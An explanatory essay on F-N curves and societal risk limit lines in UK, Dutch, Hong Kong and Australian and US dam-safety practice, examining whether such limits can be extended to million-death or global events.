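# Extending F-N curves and societal risk limits to million-death and global events

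## F-N curves, limit lines and two kinds of extrapolation

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Safety regulators in several countries use these curves to judge chemical plants, dams and transport routes. They draw a limit line on the same graph and treat a risk as intolerable if its curve rises above the line.

The people who drew these lines were thinking of accidents with tens or hundreds of deaths. A pandemic can kill millions, and some researchers argue that an engineered pathogen, a large asteroid or an advanced AI system could cause a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of the world's population, up to all of it. A limit line can be extended to a million deaths to give a "tolerable" frequency, but whether that frequency is a sensible limit depends on why the line runs where it does. Using it also requires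 knowing the real frequency of such events, which a limit line doesn't provide.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy statement by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It treats 1 in a million a year as very low for either group.

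Societal risk concerns everyone a hazard could kill. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, illustrates how this differs from individual risk with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a technical failure that kills someone. A thousand such cars cause 0.01 deaths a year on average and ten million cause 100, but each owner faces the same risk in both cases. These averages are expected deaths, calculated by multiplying each event's yearly frequency by its death toll and adding up the results. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, explains that the oil industry calls this quantity "potential loss of life".

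Professionals who use these measures still confuse them. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report encountering the argument that if 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. This is wrong because a limit on individual risk stays the same however many people are exposed.

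Expected deaths can be the same for frequent small accidents and rare large ones. TU Delft compares a system that kills one person with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and a system that kills 100 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. Both average 0.01 deaths a year, but they have different F-N curves.

### How the graph works

F is cumulative, so it counts every accident that kills N people *or more*. Hardly any accident kills exactly 137 people, so a plot of exact tolls would depend on how the analyst grouped them. Someone could also split one kind of accident into ten variants with slightly different tolls, making each look ten times rarer. The cumulative count prevents this, but Lewis lists the difficulty of reading cumulative curves among their drawbacks.

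Both axes are logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the value by ten. Tolls run from one death to thousands and frequencies from once in a few years to once in many millions of years, and ordinary axes would squash nearly all of this into a corner. Logarithmic axes also make the usual limit a straight line. The limit has the form

F(N) = C / N^a

and taking logarithms gives log F = log C − a log N. C is the frequency the regulator tolerates for accidents with one death or more, and a sets the steepness. With a slope of −1, ten times the deaths means a tenth of the tolerated frequency. With −2 it means a hundredth. TU Delft calls the first risk neutral and the second risk averse. Behind the steeper slope is catastrophe aversion, the view that one event killing N people is worse than N separate deaths, and the arguments for and against it need a discussion of their own.

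A regulator can define a limit line by choosing a slope and one anchor point, which pairs a death toll with a frequency. Some regulators add a vertical cut-off, a death toll above which they accept an event only if its frequency is below some very small value. Hong Kong's cut-off is 1,000 deaths. Others set a frequency floor, at which the line stops falling or below which they stop assessing events.

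On the graph's logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1,000 deaths to a million is as long as the stretch from one death to 1,000. A line extended past the largest death toll it was drawn to cover can therefore look like a modest addition.

### A plant with three kinds of accident

An imaginary plant has three possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 10,000 years on average. Another kills 100 people at 10⁻⁵ a year, and the worst kills 1,000 at 10⁻⁶ a year. Adding up the frequencies from the largest accident to the smallest gives the curve. The table compares the results with two limit lines.

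| Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | F(N): N or more deaths | Limit 0.01/N | Limit 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

The curve falls in steps, dropping just after 10 deaths and again just after 100. The limit lines fall continuously, so the plant compares worst with them at the right-hand end of each step, where the table tests it. The plant passes the 0.01/N limit by a factor of about nine or ten at every step. It fails 0.001/N², the Dutch reference line for industrial installations, by a factor of 11 at 10 deaths, 110 at 100 deaths and 1,000 at 1,000 deaths.

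Each accident contributes 0.001 expected deaths a year (10 × 10⁻⁴, 100 × 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 × 10⁻⁶), so the total is 0.003. Summing F(N) over every whole number from 1 to 1,000 gives the same total. If 10,000 people live nearby and share the risk equally, each faces a chance of being killed of about 3 in 10 million a year, which is below the level that HSE regards as very low. The plant's individual risk and expected deaths are unremarkable, but it still fails the Dutch line, wholly because of the line's slope.

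Two installations can also both be at the limit and have very different expected deaths. With the line 0.01/N, which has a slope of −1, a single type of accident that sits exactly on the line contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever its size. But Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a curve touching that line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000 is just as acceptable, and its expected deaths are 0.075 a year, 7.5 times as many. Høj concludes that engineers should not use such lines to evaluate risk at all. HSE accepts that the method has drawbacks but says it has proved helpful "if used sensibly".

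### The three zones

British practice divides the graph into three regions. Risks above the limit line are intolerable, and HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Risks in the lowest region are broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Haugen and Rausand stress in *Risk acceptance criteria* that a risk in this middle region is not yet acceptable, because the operator must first consider further measures.

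For societal risk, HSE's 2001 document gives a limit at only one point. It classes an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, and it refers readers elsewhere for ways of extrapolating to other tolls. HSE's 2012 guidance, as Stanley and colleagues describe it, drew a line of slope −1 through that point and put the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times lower. The upper line is therefore 0.01/N, since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, and the lower line is 0.0001/N. The imaginary plant's curve is below the upper line but above the lower one at all three tolls, so the plant is in the middle zone and its operator has to look for improvements.

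Lewis reported in 2007 that the UK offshore industry typically used a figure of about £6 million for each death averted. The plant's expected deaths over a 30-year life come to 0.09, so that figure would justify the operator spending about £540,000 to remove the risk entirely. Even this duty has been weaker in practice than the diagram suggests. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, HSE said its policy was not to enforce reductions of purely societal risks, and it asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily.

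### Where the lines and their anchor points came from

In 1967 Frank Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a boundary for nuclear reactors on a frequency-consequence graph, with the quantity of radioactive iodine released on the horizontal axis. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 plotted deaths instead, and compared a calculated curve for 100 reactors with curves for aircraft crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and meteorites. Three years later a review group reported that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In the late 1970s the Dutch province of Groningen drew its own limit lines for hazardous plants.

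The British anchor point came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE studied a cluster of refineries and storage sites in reports of 1978 and 1981. According to the 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), improvements to the sites reduced the chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

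That verdict has since produced two different anchors. An appendix to the 1992 revision describes a government committee's study of the transport of dangerous substances, which took Canvey as 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of −1, this gives 0.1/N. HSE's 2001 document also cites Canvey but attaches the same frequency to 50 deaths, which gives a line ten times stricter. The gap may be partly due to the lines' different purposes. The transport study's line was a benchmark for existing risks to existing populations, whereas HSE aimed the 2001 figure particularly at cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard. Because the two lines have the same slope, the tenfold difference persists however far anyone extends them.

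None of the reference events came close to a million deaths. Besides Canvey, HSE in 1992 used a reactor accident with 100 to 1,000 eventual deaths, an aircraft crash killing 500 or more, and a tide overtopping the Thames Barrier. The Dutch line passes through 10 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. The worst post-war accident in Western Europe that HSE cited, the overtopping of a dam in northern Italy in 1963, killed just over 2,000 people. A million deaths is 20,000 times the 50 deaths in HSE's 2001 anchor.

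### Extending the curve and extending the line

Comparing a million-death event with a limit requires extending both the F-N curve and the limit line to a million deaths. Extending the curve makes a factual claim about how often such events happen, which evidence can refute. Extending the line is a judgement about how often people should tolerate them, and evidence may bear on the reasons for that judgement but cannot settle it.

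F-N curves are built from accident records or from models. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses records of rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. Thirty-five years of data provide a lot of information about accidents that happen every few years, but very little about those that happen once in 10,000 years. For rarer events, analysts trace chains of component failures and human errors and multiply their probabilities. HSE warned in 1992 that a chance of 1 in a million calculated this way should not be taken literally, because no one can be sure they have thought of everything. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators had disabled one safety device after another to run a test.

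Extending an F-N curve can give a wrong answer even when the limit line is right. For the plant above, F multiplied by N is close to 0.001 at each of the three points, so a straight line through them predicts a million deaths at about 10⁻⁹ a year. If 0.01/N is the right limit even at that size, the plant seems to pass with a factor of ten to spare. But if only 5,000 people live within reach of its gas cloud, it cannot kill a million. An overlooked failure would produce the opposite error, making the extended curve too low. The shape of a curve in one range also does not reliably predict its shape in the next. HSE found that a reactor accident killing 100 people seemed about as likely as one killing 1,000, while much larger accidents were substantially less likely. Extending the flat part of the curve would have badly overstated the frequency of the largest disasters.

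Extrapolating a limit line can fail even when the F-N curve is exact, because the reason for the limit may not hold at higher death tolls. Lewis imagines a company that believes it would not survive if accidents with 10 or more deaths came more often than once in 10 years, or accidents with 100 or more deaths more often than once in 300 years. He joins the two points, gets a slope of about −1.5, and continues the line to higher tolls. At 10,000 deaths it permits one accident in 270,000 years. But the line was meant to protect the company's survival, and a company that 1,000 deaths would destroy has nothing further to lose at 10,000, although the people living around its plants do.

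A judgement can also fail to carry over to a different hazard with a similar toll. HSE says its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for flooding from a burst dam or crushing in a sports stadium. The Canvey judgement concerned refineries and gas tanks beside a particular town, which people tolerated for particular benefits. A slope of −1 is easier to justify extending further, because it rests on the rule that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare, whatever its size. But that rule sets only the slope of the line, and its height still depends on the anchor.

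## Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths

Hong Kong's regulators ended their sloping limit line at 1,000 deaths, where a vertical cut-off drops to a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year, or once in a billion years. An installation fails if its F-N curve is above 10⁻⁹ at 1,000 deaths, regardless of the rest of the curve.

The rule came out of land-use planning. In 1986 the government set up a committee to coordinate land use around "potentially hazardous installations", sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a dangerous material, such as 25 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) or 10 tonnes of chlorine. A government yearbook chapter, *The Environment*, dates the use of interim risk guidelines for these sites to 1988. In *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (2020), Hung and Lee of Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department write that the government published and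 adopted the guidelines in early 1990.

The interim chart had a single boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risks, which already limited accidents with 1,000 deaths to once in a billion years. The boundary applied only to new or expanding installations and to new development near existing ones. Officials did not regard it as a rigid standard, but they wanted any decision to exceed it referred to a suitably senior level of the administration.

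In 1993 the government replaced the interim version with the guidelines it still uses. These have a middle zone in which the operator must make the risk ALARP, and they cover existing installations. The individual risk limit for people outside the site stayed at 1 in 100,000 a year. The guidelines gained statutory backing in 1998, when the Environmental Impact Assessment Ordinance came into operation. The Environmental Protection Department's *Technical Memorandum on Environmental Impact Assessment Process* uses the risk guidelines as the criterion for hazard to human life.

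### What the cut-off rules out

Engineers usually write the sloping upper limit as 0.001/N, ten times stricter than HSE's 0.01/N, and put the lower boundary of the middle zone a hundred times below it. The upper limit therefore falls to 10⁻⁶ a year at 1,000 deaths, and the cut-off lowers it by another factor of 1,000 at that point.

The curve for the previous section's imaginary plant is about 10% above the Hong Kong limit at 10 and 100 deaths, which modest improvements might fix. At 1,000 deaths it is 1,000 times the limit. Suppose the operator rearranges the site so that the worst accident kills 990 people instead of 1,000, at the same frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. That accident would then just meet the limit. The change saves 10 lives in an accident expected once in a million years, yet it removes almost all of the plant's excess over the limit. Any vertical cut-off creates a jump like this,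 so the result of an assessment near it depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimated death toll.

The cut-off is a near-ban. Hung and Lee explain that an accident with more than 1,000 deaths may remain a theoretical possibility if the cumulative frequency is below 10⁻⁹ a year, which officials consider so low that the accident is "effectively non-credible". Above that frequency, there is no middle zone in which an operator could justify the risk by arguing that further precautions would cost too much.

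The government uses 10⁻⁹ per year both as a limit, refusing to accept the accident if it is more frequent than this, and as a threshold of credibility, assuming that the accident will not happen if it is less frequent. These uses are easy to confuse, but a person could reject either one without rejecting the other. Someone might think that once in a billion years is far stricter than necessary, or might doubt that any calculation can establish a frequency so low.

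*First Phase Development of the New Territories North* (2024) assessed a planned town with a sewage plant producing biogas, two fuel stations and a high-pressure gas pipeline nearby. The combined expected deaths in 2039 were 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one death in 40,000 years, and the combined F-N curve stayed in the acceptable zone. The assessment restates the cut-off in its 1993 form.

### Dense housing as the reason

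The yearbook chapter for 1990, *The Environment*, described the government's policy for large accidents as a "risk aversion" approach, under which the acceptable frequency falls as the consequences grow. Every downward-sloping limit line fits that description, including one with a slope of −1, so the description doesn't explain the cut-off. According to Hung and Lee, the government adopted the cut-off because it wanted to avoid major disasters in a very densely populated city, and the cut-off stops operators from building hazardous installations close to housing and developers from building housing near the installations.

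This is a practical concern because Hong Kong is densely populated and some hazardous sites are inside housing developments. Hung and Lee give an average of 6,880 people per square kilometre of land in 2019, but only about a quarter of the land is built up. If nearly everyone lives on that quarter, a circle with a radius of about 110 metres contains 1,000 residents on average, and a cluster of residential towers fits the same number into less space. The department's *Risk Management of Potentially Hazardous Installations* counts LPG stores in housing estates as hazardous installations, along with chlorine stores at water treatment works. A large gas fire near residential towers could reach the cut-off even if it affected only a few buildings.

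Officials apply the rule through consultation zones, which extend up to 1 kilometre from an installation. The planning committee considers any proposal that would increase the number of people living or working inside a zone. The government also moved some hazards away from people. In 1997 it replaced an explosives depot on Stonecutters Island with one farther from the city, in caverns on Lantau Island, that can't be reached by land.

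Hung and Lee report that installations exposed about 83,000 people to an individual risk above 1 in 100,000 a year in 1987. The number fell to about 1,500 in 1995, rose to 8,000 around 1998–99 as water works used more chlorine, and reached zero in 2000. This is good evidence that the overall programme worked, but weak evidence about the effect of the cut-off, because the figures measure individual risk. Moving a depot or fitting a gas scrubber would have reduced that risk with or without a special rule for 1,000 deaths.

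Hong Kong needs to keep chemical stores and tower blocks apart because its density makes it easier for an ordinary industrial accident to kill 1,000 people. A limit at 1,000 deaths will therefore affect planning decisions more often there than elsewhere. Density doesn't make those deaths worse, so as a reason for the cut-off it is tied to hazards that planners can separate from people.

The Director of Environmental Protection once called the guideline the most stringent in the world because of its 1,000-death limit. That is doubtful, because the Dutch reference line of 0.001/N² also falls to 10⁻⁹ at 1,000 deaths and is stricter than Hong Kong's 0.001/N at tolls between 1 and 1,000. Hong Kong's line is distinctive for its sudden drop at 1,000 deaths.

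Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, might also have a cut-off, but the evidence is thin. In a presentation on Flemish practice, Schaerlaekens describes a societal risk criterion that authorities often use as pass or fail, although they formally have some discretion. He plots it on axes that run to 10,000 deaths and down to 10⁻¹¹ a year, which leaves open whether the limit drops vertically. *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source*, a later paper by two Flemish officials (Schaerlaekens and Derbaix, 2022), questions the criterion itself and discusses its use for setting safety distances around industrial sites.

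### The fuel depot that lost its permit

Hong Kong's limit has had its greatest legal effect in a case where nobody had estimated the death toll. In 2002 the Airport Authority wanted to build an aviation fuel depot beside a steel mill, where furnaces and hot steel could ignite any fuel that reached them. It planned four tanks at first and up to twelve later, each holding 35,000 cubic metres, behind a containment wall 4.6 metres high. The mill's owner, Shiu Wing Steel, feared that a tank might empty all at once and send a wave of fuel over the wall.

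The Authority's assessment mentioned this accident but calculated the risk only for a loss of 10% of a tank. The assessors dismissed each known cause of total failure, arguing, for example, that quality control would prevent defective welds, monitoring would catch corrosion, and the site was not near the flight path. Officials agreed that total failure was not credible, and in August 2002 the Director of Environmental Protection approved the assessment and issued the permit. Two lower courts upheld these decisions. Most of the judges in the second held that assessors had to quantify only the accidents that they predicted, expected or anticipated at this particular depot.

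Hong Kong's highest court, the Court of Final Appeal, disagreed in *Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection* (2006). The judges began with the official chart, on which a frequency of 1 in a billion a year is unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths. Nobody "expects" an event that rare, so a method that leaves out unexpected accidents cannot supply the numbers an assessor needs to use the chart.

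The Director's lawyers also argued that an accident could be left out once its known causes had been dismissed as incredible. The judges replied that this confused the accident with its causes. Tanks at other depots had failed completely, sometimes for reasons no one had foreseen, so dismissing the known causes did not rule out the accident. The judges were also not persuaded by a department official's evidence that a calculation would have made no difference. Assessors cannot know which zone of the chart an accident belongs to until they have estimated both its frequency and its number of deaths, and nobody had estimated how many people in the mill would die.

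The published failure rates support the judges on this point. AEA Technology, a consultancy working for the Airport Authority, accepted a range of 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year for the sudden total failure of one tank. Even the lowest figure is 200 times as high as 10⁻⁹, and four tanks raise it to 8 × 10⁻⁷. Only some failures would carry burning fuel into the mill, so deaths would be less frequent than this, and the toll might have been well under 1,000. But on their own side's figures, the accident that engineers called incredible was far too likely to disregard under the chart.

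The court quashed both the approval of the assessment and the permit. It did not find the depot unsafe, and it expected a new approval to follow fairly quickly if a complete calculation showed no unacceptable risk. The Authority eventually built the depot.

### What assessors must now count

Hung and Lee say that since the judgment, assessors can no longer leave out an accident just because they think it unlikely. They must assess every accident with a frequency above 10⁻⁹ a year. They may exclude rarer ones, but if there are several, they must add up the frequencies and check whether the total matters. Fifty accidents at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year each would have a combined frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, which is 25 times the threshold.

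The judgment still allows assessors to ignore some accidents. During the earlier appeal, one judge raised the possibility of an attack by Martians, and both sides agreed that assessors need not consider fanciful events. The Court of Final Appeal based its own test on history, saying that assessors should start with accidents that have happened at similar facilities and adjust their recorded frequencies for the features of the new project. This works for fuel tanks, which have existed in large numbers for decades. A new kind of facility has no such record, and the court's method gives little guidance on accidents that have never happened anywhere.

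### Landslides

Hong Kong relaxed the cut-off for natural hazards. Its Geotechnical Engineering Office commissioned ERM-Hong Kong's *Landslides and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998), which proposed two options for interim guidelines, using the 1993 criteria for hazardous installations as a benchmark. The office planned to test the proposals on real sites before finalizing them. The landslide criteria replace the near-ban above 1,000 deaths with an "intense scrutiny" zone from 1,000 to 5,000 deaths, where a slope needs special examination but doesn't fail automatically.

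The difference probably reflects what a government can do about each hazard. It can refuse a permit for a chlorine store or make the operator move it. If a landslide from an existing hillside could kill 2,000 people in the housing estate below, the government's choices are to stabilise the slope, build barriers or move the residents, all of which take money and time. A rule that declared the risk unacceptable would not help officials decide which slopes to treat first.

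Current policy makes the same distinction. According to the Civil Engineering and Development Department's *Management of Natural Terrain Landslide Risk* (2025), the government aims to keep landslide risk as low as reasonably practicable. It studies and treats known hazards above existing buildings, but for new development it avoids hazardous areas as far as possible.

Natural pandemics and asteroid impacts resemble the hillside, since no one applies for permission to cause them. A laboratory's proposal to create a dangerous pathogen is closer to the chlorine store, because a regulator can refuse it.

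### Ten thousand deaths and a million

Hong Kong's cut-off treats an accident with 10,000 deaths the same as one with a million. Either is unacceptable above a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year and effectively non-credible below it. The limit is steepest at 1,000 deaths and flat for every larger toll.

This makes little difference to the installations that the rule covers. No chlorine store or LPG depot could plausibly kill a million people, about 13% of Hong Kong's population, and the official chart stops at 10,000 deaths. But the rule gives odd results for much larger events. An accident exactly on the floor contributes one expected death per million years if it kills 1,000 people, and one per 1,000 years if it kills a million. Although the rule was meant to prevent disasters, the expected deaths it tolerates grow in proportion to the size of the disaster.

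Extending the limit as a falling line beyond 1,000 deaths would mean choosing where to restart it. If the line continued from the top of the drop, it would reach 10⁻⁹ at a million deaths. Restarting it from the bottom with the same slope would make the limit 1,000 times stricter at every toll above 1,000. The reasons for the cut-off don't favour either choice, because they concern where to put chemical stores in a crowded city.

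Because assessors may leave out accidents with frequencies below 10⁻⁹ a year, they could also omit a million-death event with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Its expected deaths would be 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, about twenty times the total for all the hazards counted in the 2024 assessment of the new town.

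## Where the Dutch, British and dam-safety limits end

The Dutch limit line for industrial sites falls to the same level at 1,000 deaths as Hong Kong's cut-off, but with a steady slope of −2. The limit is 10⁻⁵ a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more.

The reference points stop at 1,000 deaths, but the formula, 0.001/N², can be extended to higher tolls because TU Delft defines it only by a constant and a slope, with no vertical cut-off or frequency floor. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 3,000 people. For that toll the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or once in nine billion years, which is too rare for any accident record to show that a plant meets it.

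The line is strict, but the Dutch government later changed it from a limit to a guide value. TU Delft explains that an authority approving a plant has to give its reasons whether the plant is above or below the line. The authority may accept a plant that could kill 1,000 people at a frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year, which is ten times over the line, if it can defend the decision. The limit on individual risk is firmer, at 1 in a million a year for new homes near a plant.

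The Dutch Environment and Planning Act has governed these decisions since January 2024. It requires authorities to consider the risk to groups of people inside "attention areas" around hazardous sites. The national rules no longer appear to prescribe the F-N line, but a municipality can still use it as a yardstick.

### A derivation of the Dutch slope

Dutch engineers have worked out a set of assumptions that produces a slope of −2. It comes from a committee that advised the government on flood defences, and it starts from a limit for the whole country:

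E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year from one kind of hazard, and σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies from year to year. The factor k expresses aversion to large accidents, and the committee proposed setting it to 3. The policy factor β is 100 for mountain climbing, which people choose for their own benefit, and 0.01 for a factory that others impose on them.

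Suppose that a country has M sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. Expected deaths are then Mpn, and the standard deviation is close to n√(Mp). When accidents are rare, the standard deviation is much the larger of the two, so the average can be dropped. Rearranging the rest gives a limit for each site:

p ≤ C/n², where C = (100β / (k√M))²

The death toll is squared because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the probability. With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, C is 0.001, the value for the Dutch industrial line.

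The match depends on the choice of policy factor. TU Delft lists 0.01 for a factory or an LPG filling station, which would make the line nine times stricter. Groningen had also drawn its limit lines before the committee published its method in 1985. The derivation could justify the line, but it is probably not why anyone chose it.

The formula has no maximum death toll, so it can be calculated for a million deaths as easily as for ten. But the committee chose its inputs by assuming that accident statistics reveal the risks society accepts, and it took as its baseline the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a young man dies in traffic. Those statistics are informative about cars and factories, but they contain very little about accidents with thousands of deaths and nothing about accidents larger than any on record.

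### Floods that could kill thousands

Flooding is the Dutch hazard most likely to kill thousands of people at once, and the Netherlands uses separate standards for it. The country has about 100 "dike rings", areas protected by a combination of flood defences and high ground. The committee's method applies three tests to each ring and uses the strictest result.

The test for individual risk starts from a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, which the government also proposed in 2014. If a flood would kill one in ten of the people in its path, which TU Delft considers a cautious estimate, it may happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The second test uses the formula above. With 100 dike rings and a policy factor of 0.1, C is 0.11, so the limit line is 0.11/n². The third test compares the cost of stronger dikes with the damage they would prevent. In the textbook's worked example, the individual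 test determines the required safety level for small areas with up to 10 potential deaths, and the limit line determines it for areas with many potential deaths.

At 1,000 deaths the flood line allows a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ a year, roughly 110 times what the industrial line allows. A factor of ten comes from sharing the national allowance among 100 dike rings instead of 1,000 factories. The other factor of eleven comes from the policy factor, which is higher for floods because people who live in a prosperous delta get some benefit from the risk.

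New Dutch standards for the main flood defences took effect in 2017. The government derived them from a risk assessment but expressed them as a tolerable probability that the defences fail, so engineers check a dike against that probability rather than a death toll. The method has no cut-off, and the 0.11/n² line keeps falling as the number of potential deaths rises. A cut-off would not suit Dutch floods or Hong Kong's landslides, because regulators cannot prevent a natural hazard by refusing a permit.

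### Britain's single point

HSE's 2001 criterion sets a limit for only one death toll. The limit is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, which HSE took from the Canvey Island decision. HSE described its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, not rigid benchmarks.

In later guidance for inspectors of major hazard sites, HSE assumed that the 2001 point lay on a line with a slope of −1, and said its Risk Assessment Policy Unit had confirmed this. HSE acknowledged in the same guidance that the UK had adopted no criterion for societal risk other than that point. It has since withdrawn the guidance.

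HSE didn't say where its inspectors' lines ended, but the upper line seems to have stopped at 1,000 deaths and the lower line at 100. Inspectors needed a single number to compare with a site's expected deaths, and HSE set the upper boundary at 75,000 without stating a unit. If the unit is millionths of a death a year, the boundary is 0.075 deaths a year, which matches Høj's total for a curve that follows 0.01/N up to 1,000 deaths. Extending that line to a million deaths would nearly double the total, to 0.144. The lower boundary was 520, which fits the line 0.0001/N summed only as far as 100 deaths.

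HSE cited past accidents in a footnote to support the slope of −1 in its screening method, but past accidents are evidence about F-N curves, not about what the limits should be.

The point has never worked as a strict limit. Kevin O'Donnell's *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (2009) reported HSE estimates that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. He wrote that the UK still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk. HSE was then testing the idea at seven sites in three local authority areas. For planning advice, he showed sample comparison lines on a chart that ran to 10,000 deaths, with no extra strictness for large accidents. A site whose curve was well above the top line would attract firm advice against new development nearby.

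Ordinary planning advice at the time had no limit on the total number of people at risk. HSE advised against most new housing if a hypothetical resident's chance of death was above 10 in a million a year. It considered the number of people in the proposed development, but according to O'Donnell it ignored those already living around the site.

In 2001 HSE addressed much larger accidents, writing that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this is a vertical cut-off, stricter than Hong Kong's because no frequency would be low enough. But HSE never said how many deaths would count as too extreme.

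The bans that HSE gave as examples don't help to fill the gap, because none of the hazards could kill a large number of people in a single accident. The bans covered a chemical that causes cancer, the use of raw lead in pottery glazes, and the employment of people under 18 in certain work with lead. The reasons were that no one could be confident of controlling the hazard, or that the public objected to exposing young people to it.

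Below the limit, HSE handled large accidents through the duty to reduce risks. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* repeats legal guidance that judgements about whether a precaution costs too much should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go", which in practice means spending more for each death averted. HSE valued an averted death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that operators near the intolerable limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit, or £16.5 million. It admitted that it was still unclear how the multiplier should rise with risk. If ten is the maximum, an accident with 10,000 deaths could have the same multiplier as one with a million, although the larger accident would still count for more in expected deaths.

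### Australia's flat floor

Dam engineers have borrowed British ideas about tolerable risk, despite HSE's warning about burst dams. A large reservoir can stand above a whole town, so they must also account for death tolls that few chemical plants could cause.

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), a professional body, set a limit on the frequency of dam failures that fell as the number of deaths rose, then levelled off at a floor. *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter by the US Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers, gives the history. For existing dams, the limit was 0.001/N, so a failure that killed 10 or more people had to be rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year. The floor was 10⁻⁶ a year in 1994, and ANCOLD raised it to 10⁻⁵ in 2003. For new dams and major enlargements, both the sloping limit and the floor were ten times lower. The 2003 figures predate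 ANCOLD's 2022 revision of its guidelines.

Raising the floor also made the line go flat at 100 deaths instead of 1,000. Under the 2003 rule, an existing dam that could kill 10,000 people faced the same limit as one that could kill 100. A dam exactly on the floor would cause an average of 0.001 deaths a year if its failure would kill 100 people, and 0.1 if it would kill 10,000. Had the line kept falling, the limit at 10,000 deaths would have been 10⁻⁷ a year, a hundred times stricter.

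ANCOLD called the floor "without precedent". ANCOLD, as quoted by the Bureau of Reclamation, defended it as the lowest risk that engineers could realistically assure, given their knowledge of dams and their methods of estimating risk. Many old dams were built with very poor technology, and it is impracticable to bring them up to modern standards. The choice was to accept the floor or abandon the dam, and ANCOLD considered dams too useful to abandon.

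Historical failure rates support the first part of this argument. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s put the overall rate of dam failure somewhat above 1 in 10,000 per dam per year. Later work on dams that had survived their first five years found about 0.8 in 10,000. The floor of 10⁻⁵ is already about eight times lower than that, and an engineer has little evidence for claiming a much lower figure for an old dam.

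The second part is weaker. Whether to abandon a dam should depend partly on how many people it could kill, but ANCOLD gave the same answer for every toll above 100. A community might reasonably keep an old dam that endangers 100 people and drain one that endangers 10,000, even if both are equally likely to fail. What engineers can assure is also no guide to how much risk people should tolerate. If no one can show that a hazard is rare enough, that could equally be a reason to do without it.

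### Special review above 1,000 deaths

The dam safety regulator in New South Wales used the same sloping line but treated the largest failures separately. In its 2006 guidelines, which the Bureau of Reclamation quotes, it wrote that society would see the loss of more than 1,000 lives as a catastrophe on an international scale, and that the federal government might have to intervene. It also had little confidence in any estimated failure probability below 1 in 100,000 a year. It therefore promised to weigh these facts "very carefully" before accepting an existing dam that could kill more than 1,000 people.

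This led to a special category for existing dams with a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ a year and more than 1,000 potential deaths. For these dams, officials decide what to do after critically reviewing the risks and the costs and benefits of the alternatives. Every dam in the category has a failure probability at least ten times lower than the lowest the regulator thought anyone could estimate with confidence.

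Two American agencies adopted similar rules. The Bureau of Reclamation owns 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm. The Army Corps of Engineers runs its own dam safety programme. Its 2014 chart has an area beyond 1,000 deaths labelled "Low Probability - High Consequence Events" and ends at 10,000 deaths.

In 2019 the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers explained why they had rejected both a frequency below which engineers could stop looking for improvements and a ban on dams whose failure could kill more than some number of people. They said that estimates below about 1 in a million a year are extremely uncertain, and that officials might use them to avoid a difficult decision. A ban could force the agencies to close dams with very valuable benefits. They preferred to examine each case carefully and make sure that the owner had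 done everything reasonable, which could include consulting the public or studying extra layers of defence that might not be cost-effective.

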